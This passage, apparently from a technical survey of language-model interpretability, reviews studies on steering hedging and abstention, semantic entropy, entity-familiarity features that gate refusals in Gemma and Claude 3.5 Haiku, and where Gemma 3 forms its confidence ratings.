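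The sorting was based on what the model said, not on whether it was right, so steering should work whether or not hedging depends on an accuracy signal. The experiment shows that one vector per layer is enough to control hedging and that nearly the same vector works for different kinds of question. The stronger claim that a single direction governs verbal uncertainty would need an ablation, which Ji and colleagues did not run.

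Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, ran a test of this kind on Qwen3-4B using short puzzles, such as whether a pencil is in the blue box when the text has ruled out one or both of the other two boxes. They split the computation of the feed-forward blocks into learned features and picked 20 that were more active in the uncertain puzzles and that pushed the model toward "might" or "could". Suppressing them cut the share of uncertain puzzles answered with suitable doubt from 99% to 0%, on puzzles the model had mostly got right before. Suppressing random features had no such effect.

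Boosting the same features also turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know" when the instructions allowed abstention, so hedging and abstention seem to depend partly on the same features in this model. But when the model had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, boosting them moved only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings below 5. The puzzles also include explicit information about what is and isn't known, so they test whether the model detects uncertainty in a text, which may differ from detecting gaps in its own knowledge.

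*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports a steering experiment that comes closer to testing what causes a refusal, because it sorts questions by content. Some pairs of questions differ in one phrase, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel. Other pairs contrast clear questions with ambiguous ones, or harmless requests with harmful ones. Adding the difference vector from these pairs to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random vectors had no effect, and vectors from unmatched questions worked less well than those from matched pairs.

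The sorted questions could have differed internally in ways that did not affect abstention, so the sorting did not guarantee this result. The result still does not isolate an accuracy signal, because invented titles are also unfamiliar and the vector may represent familiarity rather than an estimate of whether an answer would be right. The vector from each kind of pair also affected abstention on the other kinds, which suggests that all three vectors contain a general push toward refusing. *The Value Axis* (2026) suggests more broadly that directions like the one for hedging could be components of a general signal of whether the model is on the right track.

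### Semantic entropy

To find out whether hedging follows uncertainty, Ji and colleagues needed a measure of uncertainty that does not depend on how an answer sounds. They used semantic entropy, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had described it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The model answers one question several times, usually ten, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second model groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in the groups, then

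H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If all ten differ, H is ln 10, or about 2.30.

One of the published examples asks when McDonald's sold 1 million burgers. Four of Llama's ten replies declined to answer, three gave a date in the 1950s, and the other three each formed a group of their own. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so H is 1.42. (This is the simplest version of the measure. The standard version also weights each answer by its probability.)

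Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning because a model can assign high probability to one fact but spread that probability across many phrasings. Farquhar and colleagues found that, across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without the grouping.

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently. Llama kept answering 6 when asked to divide a third by a half, so its semantic entropy was 0 although the correct answer is two-thirds. The grouping of answers can also be wrong. It put 1954 and 1955 together in the McDonald's example and separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" in one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples.

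A consistent refusal causes a different problem. When asked which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding, Llama replied ten times that it had no information. All ten replies mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be if the model had correctly named the Clangers ten times. Verbal uncertainty is at its maximum, so the two measures disagree completely even though the model's words fit its lack of knowledge.

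### How closely hedging follows semantic entropy

Across questions, Ji and colleagues found these correlations between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy:

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

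Consistent refusals could account for nearly all of the apparent disconnection in the smaller Llama's PopQA figure. The model refused 31% of the PopQA questions every time. Suppose that on all the other questions its verbal uncertainty exactly equalled its semantic entropy (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), with values spread evenly over the range. The correlation on those questions would be 1, but adding the 31% with an entropy of 0 and a verbal uncertainty of 1 would lower it to 0.04. A correlation of 0.05 is therefore compatible with anything from tight coupling to none, and the average of 0.34 has the same problem.

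The other two datasets are more informative because Llama consistently refused only 1.4% of TriviaQA questions and 3.2% of NQ-Open questions. By the same calculation, refusals alone would lower a perfect correlation to 0.92 and 0.82, far above the observed 0.59 and 0.38. Refusals don't fully explain the low correlations on PopQA either. Mistral refused only 15.4% of those questions, which would allow a correlation of at least 0.37, but the observed value was 0.15.

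Some of the remaining gap must come from noise in semantic entropy, because the estimate uses ten samples and an imperfect grouping. The choice of measure also matters, since in preliminary tests for *MetaFaith*, uncertainty measures other than agreement among repeated answers poorly matched how decisive the wording was.

Even so, studies that don't use semantic entropy, or don't count refusals as hedges, also find a loose connection. Yona and colleagues also found only a weak relation after excluding refusals. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compares unprompted hedging directly with correctness. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, but the wording predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

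### Setting the amount of hedging from outside

If hedging follows uncertainty too loosely, steering can tighten the connection. Ji and colleagues first estimate both quantities for a question, and then steer the model with a strength that depends on the gap between them:

α = clip(H / ln N − VU, 0, max)

N is the number of sampled answers, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and a cap. Suppose a model states an answer with a verbal uncertainty of 0.10, but its ten sampled answers have a semantic entropy of 1.42. Dividing the entropy by ln 10 gives 0.62, and subtracting the verbal uncertainty gives an α of 0.52. If the model already hedges more than its entropy warrants, α is 0, so the method can only increase hedging.

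(The printed formula cannot exceed 1, yet raising the cap from 3 to 5 changed the results for Qwen. The cap presumably also scales the gap.)

The results for Llama-3.1-8B below are percentages of all questions. A confident hallucination is a wrong answer with verbal uncertainty below a threshold.

| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident hallucinations before | 23.3 | 40.2 | 33.7 | 32.4 |
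| Confident hallucinations after | 19.0 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, using random vectors | 20.1 | 35.2 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| All wrong answers after | 21.2 | 32.7 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Correct answers before | 71.3 | 50.7 | 23.5 | 48.5 |
| Correct answers after | 70.6 | 47.7 | 21.0 | 46.4 |
| Refusals before | 5.4 | 9.1 | 42.8 | 19.1 |
| Refusals after | 8.2 | 19.6 | 55.8 | 27.9 |

Llama's confident hallucinations fell by 10.1 points on average, mostly because the model refused more questions. Its rate of wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 25.7%, which accounts for 6.7 of those points because the researchers counted all of the original wrong answers as confident. The other 3.4 points come from wrong answers that Llama still gave but now hedged. The researchers had aimed to add graded doubt to answers instead of suppressing them. Qwen came closer to that aim, with 8.5 of its 13.5 points coming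 from hedged answers.

Steering added 8.8 refusals per 100 questions, but a net 6.7 replaced wrong answers and only 2.1 replaced right ones. Before steering, 60% of the answers Llama attempted were right, so refusing at random would have replaced about 5.3 right answers. Semantic entropy therefore contained information about errors that was missing from Llama's original wording.

Steering made the model withhold some correct answers because the entropy estimate was noisy. Llama correctly named Auroras Encore as the winner of the 2013 Grand National in all four published samples, but the samples differed in details such as the jockey and the winning time, and the semantic entropy was estimated at 1.83. After steering, the model declined to name the winner.

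Random vectors of matching strength produced 4.4 points of the 10.1-point fall, and 3.2 points of the 4.3-point fall on TriviaQA. The hedging direction has a clear effect of its own on NQ-Open and PopQA, but on TriviaQA it adds little to the effect of any disturbance. A change in scoring may also contribute to the fall under random vectors, because the researchers applied the confidence threshold only after steering.

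The correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy rose from 0.34 to 0.55 on average. This doesn't show whether Llama uses its uncertainty, because the researchers computed the entropy themselves and then adjusted the hedging to match.

They also tried a version that needs no repeated sampling. Following *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), they trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state at the end of the question, and added probes for verbal uncertainty. When the probes set the steering strengths, confident hallucinations fell to 22.3% on TriviaQA, 28.5% on NQ-Open and 29.7% on PopQA. Only the NQ-Open rate is lower than with random vectors, whose strengths were set using the more accurate sampled estimates.

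The NQ-Open result is the most relevant to whether the model uses its internal uncertainty. Before Llama began to answer, its hidden state held enough information for an outside controller to determine where to add doubt, but much of that information was not reflected in Llama's wording. The probes and the formula connected the hidden state to what the model expressed, as they do in a later method that reads accuracy from hidden states and steers numerical ratings to match.

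## How a familiar name switches off a model's default refusal

When some language models decline to answer a question, they seem to rely on an internal signal of whether the name in it is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. These findings concern refusals for lack of knowledge, not refusals of harmful requests.

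### Splitting a hidden state into features

A hidden state mixes many kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the state x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

There are many more directions than numbers in x, but only a few of the activations a₁, a₂, … are above zero for any one token. Training produces this sparsity by minimizing the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for every active direction. Each direction, with its activation, is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the text on which it is active.

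Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labeled examples. The experimenter searches its learned features for ones that respond to the property of interest, rather than building a direction from two groups of trials, as in a difference of means. If d₁ is a feature's direction and a₁ is its activation, adding αd₁ to the hidden state is the same as raising a₁ by α.

### Features for known and unknown names

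Ferrando and colleagues used published sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 7,000 to 11,000 names each for basketball players, movies, cities and songs, and had the model complete statements about them, such as where a player was born. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

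They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's separation score is the share of known names on which it is active minus the share of unknown names (or the reverse, for features that detect unknown names). For example, a feature active on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75 for players. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and kept the top ones, so a feature that worked only for movies would not qualify.

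The best features were in the middle layers. One is active on LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the made-up player Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine". On songs released after the training data ended, the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B was active 53% of the time and the known-name feature 6%. In all three models, the features' activations had almost no correlation (at most 0.07) with how predictable the words of a name are, which suggests that the features don't merely track predictability.

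Ji and colleagues sorted questions by how the model answered, so their vector was almost certain to affect hedging. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by whether the model got facts about them right, and they did this in the base model, before Google had trained it to decline questions. Steering with the features they found could easily have had no effect on refusals.

### Turning refusals on and off

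On 100 questions about unknown names, boosting the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of name. Boosting the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent a fact about Wilson Brown when the model had declined to answer without the boost. For comparison, the researchers boosted ten random features at the same layer and strength.

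The researchers also removed the unknown-name direction by altering every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along it. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the chat model needs this direction to refuse. However, they did not report removing random directions for comparison, so general damage to the model could explain some of the drop.

Gemma 2 9B showed similar but weaker effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, boosting the unknown-name feature raised refusals and removing its direction lowered them, but boosting the known-name feature did not lower them.

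The boosts were very strong, about twice the length of the hidden state. One published series shows the replies at increasing strengths. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unfamiliar to the model. At a strength of 200, it replied that it lacked access to such information. At 500, within the range the researchers used, it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, and from 700 upward its replies began to break down.

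Ferrando and colleagues also found a way these features could affect recall. In Gemma 2, attention heads in later layers copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer starts. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Boosting the known-name feature increased this attention, and boosting the unknown-name feature usually reduced it. The table shows in how many of ten comparisons each effect was significantly larger than that of a random feature.

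| Model | Known-name feature raises attention | Unknown-name feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

(In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-name feature passed 9 of the 10 comparisons.)

This makes the steering result harder to interpret, because boosting the unknown-name feature might make a model decline either by triggering refusals or by stopping it from retrieving the facts. In the second case, the model would really be unable to answer, but only because of the experimenter's intervention.

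The same features had less influence when the question was about the model's own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". The model leaned toward "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering moved the answers in the expected direction, but only slightly.

### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

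Lindsey and colleagues traced how such a signal could produce a refusal. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat format which sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it could find no definitive record of such a person.

To explain the difference, the researchers used a replacement model, in which about 30 million features take the place of the original's feed-forward blocks. Because these features reproduce the blocks' computation, rather than describing a hidden state at one layer as a sparse autoencoder's features do, the researchers could estimate how much each feature raised or lowered others on a given prompt.

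In the resulting diagram, features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, so refusal is the default. Names strengthen this default, because "unknown name" features are also active unless something suppresses them. Features related to sports push toward naming a sport, but in Batkin's case the push toward an apology is stronger. For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

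The researchers tested this account by changing features in the original model:

| Question | Normal reply | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Boost known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress known-answer features | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Boost unknown-name features | No refusal |
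| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Boost known-answer features | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper Karpathy did not write | Suppress known-answer features | Eventually declines |

The last two questions show how a partly familiar name can change the model's answer. Batson co-wrote the study, and the model answered that it could not confidently name one of his papers, with none of the known-answer features active. Karpathy is a well-known deep learning researcher, and the model credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features until the model declined. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model couldn't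 name one of his papers.

The third row of the table fits the diagram less well. Jordan's known-answer features may have kept suppressing the refusal while the researchers boosted the unknown-name features, which would explain the result without contradicting the diagram. But Lindsey and colleagues had to use changes much larger than the features' normal activations to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also generally suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which goes further than ablation. The Karpathy result is therefore weaker evidence that the model would have declined if the known-answer features had simply been inactive.

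### What the replacement model leaves out

The diagram describes the replacement model, which only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues add correction terms for the differences on each prompt, but these terms have no interpretation, so the explanation omits any part of the mechanism they contain. The researchers also group related features by hand and remove features with little estimated influence.

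The replacement model doesn't explain attention either. In the companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace only the feed-forward blocks and copy the attention patterns from the original model. But in Gemma 2, recognizing a name changes how strongly later heads attend to it. If Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar, the diagram would show that the model retrieved the facts but not why.

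Interventions on the original model avoid only some of these problems. The technique holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some of the predicted effects within those layers follow automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's replies. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. The diagram is good evidence that this mechanism exists, but we can't tell from it how many of the model's refusals or invented answers the mechanism explains.

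### Other models

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) follows up on earlier work on familiarity by testing Gemma-4-12B on Polish athletes. The steering vector was the average hidden state for 42 famous athletes minus the average for 84 obscure or invented ones. Steering the model toward "unfamiliar" on the famous names raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Steering it toward "familiar" on the obscure or invented names lowered refusals from 73% to 0%, and the model fluently invented biographies instead.

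These pushes were about 39% and 13% as long as the hidden state, much smaller than those of Ferrando and colleagues, although Brzezinka applied them at every token. Random vectors of the same length never produced a refusal in Polish. At the strengths where the familiarity vector had its full effect, the random vectors made every answer unusable. This comparison shows that the familiarity vector is unusual, but it doesn't rule out that the vector works through a feature that accompanies familiarity, such as popularity. Brzezinka also notes that the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses familiarity to decide whether to decline. Showing that would require intervening only on the prompt, with names that weren't used to build the vector.

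In three other models, Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B, a probe could use the hidden states to tell real names from invented ones (with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93), yet none of the models refused once in 1,600 answers. Gemma-4-12B did refuse 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, but only 3% of the time for cities. Whether familiarity affects refusals evidently depends on what later training has connected it to.

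Refusal isn't the default in every chat model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions. The model declined 147, all of them about events after its training data ended. It never declined any of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. This model seems to answer by default, and a recent date seems to prompt a refusal more readily than an unfamiliar fact does.

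Kazei also shows that the way researchers count refusals matters. Steering Qwen3-1.7B just before its first word made every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third were refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without steering, produced refusals at the same rate. The steering vector came from a late layer and from trials sorted by whether the model had refused, so it probably controls the opening words and not the assessment behind them. Ferrando and colleagues detected refusals by searching for whole stock phrases, which is safer than checking the first word but could still count a reply that declines and then answers as a refusal.

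The base version of Gemma 2 2B has no default refusal, according to an informal replication, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, which fits the view that chat training creates the default. The post also shows why such experiments need random controls. Removing the 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin cut the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing the same number of random features had about the same effect.

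### Familiarity with a name and knowledge of a fact

A model's familiarity with a name helps predict whether its answer will be right, and in Gemma and Claude it also influences whether the model declines to answer. But familiarity is a coarse signal of accuracy, because it is much the same for every question about the same person.

That is a serious limitation, because models often know only some of the facts about a name. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B got at least one fact right and at least one wrong for 1,865 of 3,669 names. A signal for the name alone cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones in these cases.

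A model can register a name as familiar even when it has no reliable knowledge of the person. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. In each, a probe separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet when asked about 42 famous athletes five times each, the smallest model was correct all five times for none of them, and the largest for 19. (With a more lenient judge that forgave omissions and cut-off answers, the counts were 6 and 33.) Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the four models together refused twice and hedged once.

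An unfamiliar name doesn't guarantee a refusal either. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four chat models about made-up subjects, such as which constellation contains the star Bolo-03459. How often the models invented an answer depended strongly on the kind of fact requested. They did so more often when a single linear rule approximately maps subjects to their answers, perhaps because such a rule can produce a plausible answer for any subject. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognize 14% to 20% of invented names.

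A model can also decline when it knows the answer. In a follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, asking a model to play a preschool student activated its "I don't know" features for a question it could normally answer.

A better test of whether a model uses its knowledge of a particular fact would compare questions about the same name, some of which the model can answer and some of which it can't. The name's familiarity then couldn't explain any difference in refusals. Tamoyan and colleagues offer some evidence of a signal for individual facts. Their probes on Gemma 2 predicted, with an AUROC of about 0.90, whether the model could recall a fact. However, the researchers counted a fact as known if most of the words of the correct answer were among the model's 500 likeliest tokens, and as forgotten if most were in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. That leaves out many of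 the difficult cases in between, and a model can give a wrong answer even when the words of the right one are among its 500 likeliest tokens.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of this kind in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model. They excluded refusals and sorted the remaining answers by whether they were right. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. They used the feature only to predict errors and did not test whether boosting it would make the model decline to answer. Tamoyan and colleagues did not intervene on their signal either.

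## Where in the network a confidence score is computed

The features that switch refusals on and off in Gemma and Claude respond to a name, before the model answers. A confidence rating comes after an answer and should reflect that answer, so it may depend on a different signal. Kumaran and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model from Google, produces its confidence ratings on TriviaQA questions.

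Gemma first answered each question. In a second prompt, it saw the question and its answer and had to pick one of the ten confidence classes without writing its reasoning. It got 77.4% of the questions right. Its ratings carried some information about its errors, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

### Stored or computed on demand

The two tokens that matter most in the second prompt are the newline directly after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the first token of its rating. More than a hundred tokens of instructions, including the list of classes, lie between them.

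Kumaran and colleagues describe two ways the model might compute its confidence. In just-in-time computation, the model works out a rating only once the prompt has asked for one, by gathering information from the question and the answer at the final colon. In cached retrieval, the model computes its confidence as soon as the answer is complete, stores it at the newline and retrieves it later.

The newline helps tell these apart because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The request for a rating comes after the newline, so it cannot affect the newline's state.

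These experiments can show that confidence forms before the request. It is a reasonable guess that it also forms while the model writes an ordinary answer, but the experiments don't show this, because Gemma was reading back an answer from an earlier run. The prompt for that run had also opened with the confidence instructions. The second prompt begins by announcing an answer that the model gave before, which might itself trigger some evaluation.

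### Steering

Kumaran and colleagues computed a separate "Almost certain" minus "No chance" vector for each position and layer. They scaled the vector to 6% or 15% of the hidden state's length, then added it to or subtracted it from the hidden state of one token at one layer.

Adding the vector at the newline raised the confidence ratings and adding its opposite lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect was strongest at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the newline or at an earlier colon in the instructions.

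The researchers had sorted the trials by stated confidence, so a vector from the final colon was almost certain to change the rating. It was less obvious that a vector from the newline would also change it, about ten layers earlier and at a position where the model had not yet seen the request for a rating.

General disturbance does not explain the effect well. At layer 25, the weaker push left the newline's state about as similar to the original as states from different trials normally are to each other. The stronger push took it somewhat outside that range, although the paper says all the interventions stayed within it. But an equally large shift at the next token had no effect.

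Steering still does not rule out on-demand computation. The activations at the newline might encode information about the answer, such as how well known it is, and the model might use that information to compute a rating at the final colon. Changing the information at the newline would then change the rating too.

### Patching, ablation and swaps

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the newline's state is enough to produce a rating. In 200 trials with high ratings, they first removed the answer's content from the model's input by replacing the input vector of every answer token with an average over other trials. Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest class. The researchers then restored the original state at a single token and a single layer.

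Restoring the network's state at the newline in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, and restoring the state at the next token recovered none. If a rating had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, a recovery of 24.3% would raise it only to 0.27, which is still in the class "Chances are slight". Restoring the state at the final colon in late layers recovered almost all of the lost confidence, which is expected because the network turns that state directly into the rating.

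Replacing the newline's state with an average over 50 high-rated and 50 low-rated trials partly disrupted the ratings. The effect again peaked earlier at the newline (layer 25) than at the final colon (after layer 30), and there was no effect at the next token. The researchers measured how often the first token of the rating changed and how much the model's preference for its original class shrank. Neither measure shows whether the ratings became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

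A follow-up from the same lab did measure this, for a different output. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma its own answers and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each. They measured how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones with a statistic called d′, which is 0 for guessing. It was 1.20 without any intervention. Ablating the newline alone changed it by at most 0.06, at any layer. Ablating the last token of the answer at layer 27 lowered it to 0.82, and ablating both lowered it to 0.31. The two tokens seem to carry much the same information, so the newline is one copy and not the only one. (Steering at the last answer token had also worked in the study of stated confidence, but the researchers set that token aside because it is part of the answer.)

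Patching and ablation don't show whether the newline stores confidence or just a copy of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues addressed this by swapping the newline's state between trials. They used 400 high-rated and 400 low-rated trials as recipients and matched donors to them by question and answer length. High ratings fell when the state came from a low-rated trial, and low ratings rose when it came from a high-rated trial. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between similarly rated trials. The effect peaked at layer 26.

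The researchers go too far in concluding that the newline holds more than features of the content that correlate with confidence. Moving the newline's state would also move any feature that tends to accompany high ratings, such as the subject's familiarity.

### Blocking attention

The best evidence against the idea that the model computes its confidence only at the final colon comes from experiments that set the attention between two tokens to zero. This stops information from passing directly from the earlier token to the later one.

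With the full prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed the first token of the rating in about 10% of trials. This was no more than in the control, which blocked attention from the colon to the token after the newline. Blocking attention from the colon to the newline itself had no effect either. Kumaran and colleagues suspected that the information was reaching the colon through the instructions in between, so they cut the prompt to a single line asking for a score from 0 to 9 and blocked attention over 12 layers at a time.

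| Prompt | Blocked connection | First tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Final colon reading the newline | About 21% |
| Short | Final colon reading the question and answer | About 10% |
| Short | Final colon reading the token after the newline (control) | About 10% |
| Short | Newline reading the answer | About 20% |
| Full | All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
| Full | All later tokens reading the answer | 70% |
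| Full | The same, except that the newline can read the answer | 40% |

With the short prompt, information from the newline does reach the final colon and affect the score, mainly at layers 30 to 36. Information from the answer reaches the newline earlier, at layers 22 to 28, as one would expect if the model stores its confidence at the newline and retrieves it later. The effect is modest, though. Blocking the connection between the newline and the colon changes about 11 more scores per hundred than the control does, and almost four-fifths of scores keep the same first token.

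With the full prompt, however, 70% of first tokens changed when no later token had access to the answer, and 40% changed when only the newline did. The newline therefore passes on much of the information the rating needs. But many ratings also seem to depend on the instruction tokens having direct access to the answer. Those tokens come after the newline, where the request is already visible, so some of the computation could happen there. The experiments make on-demand computation unlikely at the final colon, but it remains more plausible at the tokens between the newline and the colon.

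### Before the answer

The newline might also just repeat an assessment that the model made from the question alone. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues intervened at the colon immediately before the answer. Steering and ablation had no effect there, and restoring the colon's state after corruption recovered no confidence. A probe also found much less information about the rating at the colon than at the newline. The rating seems to depend on something that forms after the answer appears, although information about the question could still reach the newline through other tokens.

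The result is different when the prompt includes candidate answers. In their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma four options with each question. Gemma's state at the last token of the question, before the options, explained close to none of the variance in the confidence Gemma later stated. Its state at the colon before the answer explained up to 39%. Gemma apparently starts to evaluate the candidates as soon as they appear in the prompt.

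The model also evaluates answers that it did not write. In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues gave the model wrong answers to 1,929 questions. Its average stated confidence was 0.31 for plausible wrong answers, 0.12 for clearly wrong answers on the right topic and 0.06 for answers to a different question. The questions were the same in all three conditions, so familiarity with their subjects cannot explain the differences. This counts against the simplest version of the common-cause account.

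### What the newline's state contains

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence summarizes the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. They used six measures based on log probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance across the answer's tokens, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the model's internal state at the newline token explained a further 38% at layer 40, the layer where it helped most.

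The word probabilities were informative despite their low figure, which shows only that the ratings had little to do with them. The mean word probability predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the ratings did.

The paper also gives a higher figure, about 75% (unrelated to the AUROC of 0.75), for the share of the variance in stated confidence that the newline's state explains. This figure comes from the separate comparison with the colon before the answer, in which a probe used the newline's state without first controlling for the word probabilities. That difference in method can't explain the whole gap, because 10% and 38% add up to only 48%.

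The rest may be due to how the researchers fitted the probes. Each state contains 5,376 numbers and the main probing experiments used 3,000 trials, so a probe can easily fit noise unless the researchers penalize large weights. They fixed the penalty's strength in the 38% analysis, but in the comparison they used the strength that worked best for the colon before the answer. If the fixed penalty was too weak, 38% is an underestimate.

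Either figure could also include information that the model never uses to produce the rating. Layer 40 is well past the layers where steering the newline's state works best, and by layer 36 the final colon has already received most of the information it gets from earlier tokens. Probes also found information about the rating at the token after the newline, where none of the interventions had an effect.

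### First-order and second-order confidence

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra 38% as a sign of a second-order evaluation. They borrow the distinction between first-order and second-order confidence from *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017), a theoretical paper on how people judge their own choices.

Fleming and Daw's models concern a choice between two options, such as whether something on a screen is moving left or right. Suppose the person has a noisy impression x, which averages +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with a standard deviation of 1. If x is −0.2, the person answers "left". On the first-order account the confidence comes from the same x, and Bayes' rule gives

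P(left is correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.60

This can never fall below 0.5, because an impression that favored "right" would have produced the answer "right". A purely first-order system therefore cannot detect its own mistakes.

Now suppose a further impression of +1.0 arrives after the answer. The two impressions together favor "right", and the probability that "left" was correct falls to 0.17. The person can now detect the error, but Fleming and Daw call this postdecisional rather than second-order, because the new evidence is only added to the evidence behind the choice.

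On their second-order account, the system that computes confidence has its own noisy signal about the motion. It has no direct access to x and uses the person's answer as evidence about x. Even if its own signal is neutral, its confidence may be about 70%, because it takes into account that the person's answers are usually right.

The postdecisional and second-order models both allow for error detection and for confidence that goes beyond the original evidence, so finding error detection or such confidence in a language model does not establish a second-order account. In their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues describe a similar pattern as consistent with a second-order reading but not as uniquely establishing it.

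When a model answers in its own words, the word probabilities depend on phrasing as well as meaning, so they are also an imperfect measure of first-order evidence. The newline could store how strongly the model favored a fact, regardless of phrasing. That would be first-order information that the six measures miss.

In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues estimated how reliably Gemma could answer each question by sampling 20 answers to it. After they allowed for this estimate, the newline's state still helped to predict whether the model would change its answer when asked to try again. The state therefore probably reflects more than how well the model knows the topic. It could still be a first-order signal about the particular answer, and the study tested whether it predicted a change of answer, not a confidence rating.

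### Other models and prompts

When Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma for a number from 0 to 100 instead of one of the ten classes, the effects again appeared at earlier layers for the newline than for the final colon. Qwen 2.5 7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, showed the same order and comparable effects, except that steering was weaker. Qwen seldom used the extreme classes, so the researchers had to contrast "Likely" with "Unlikely" trials, and that narrower contrast may have weakened the steering vectors.

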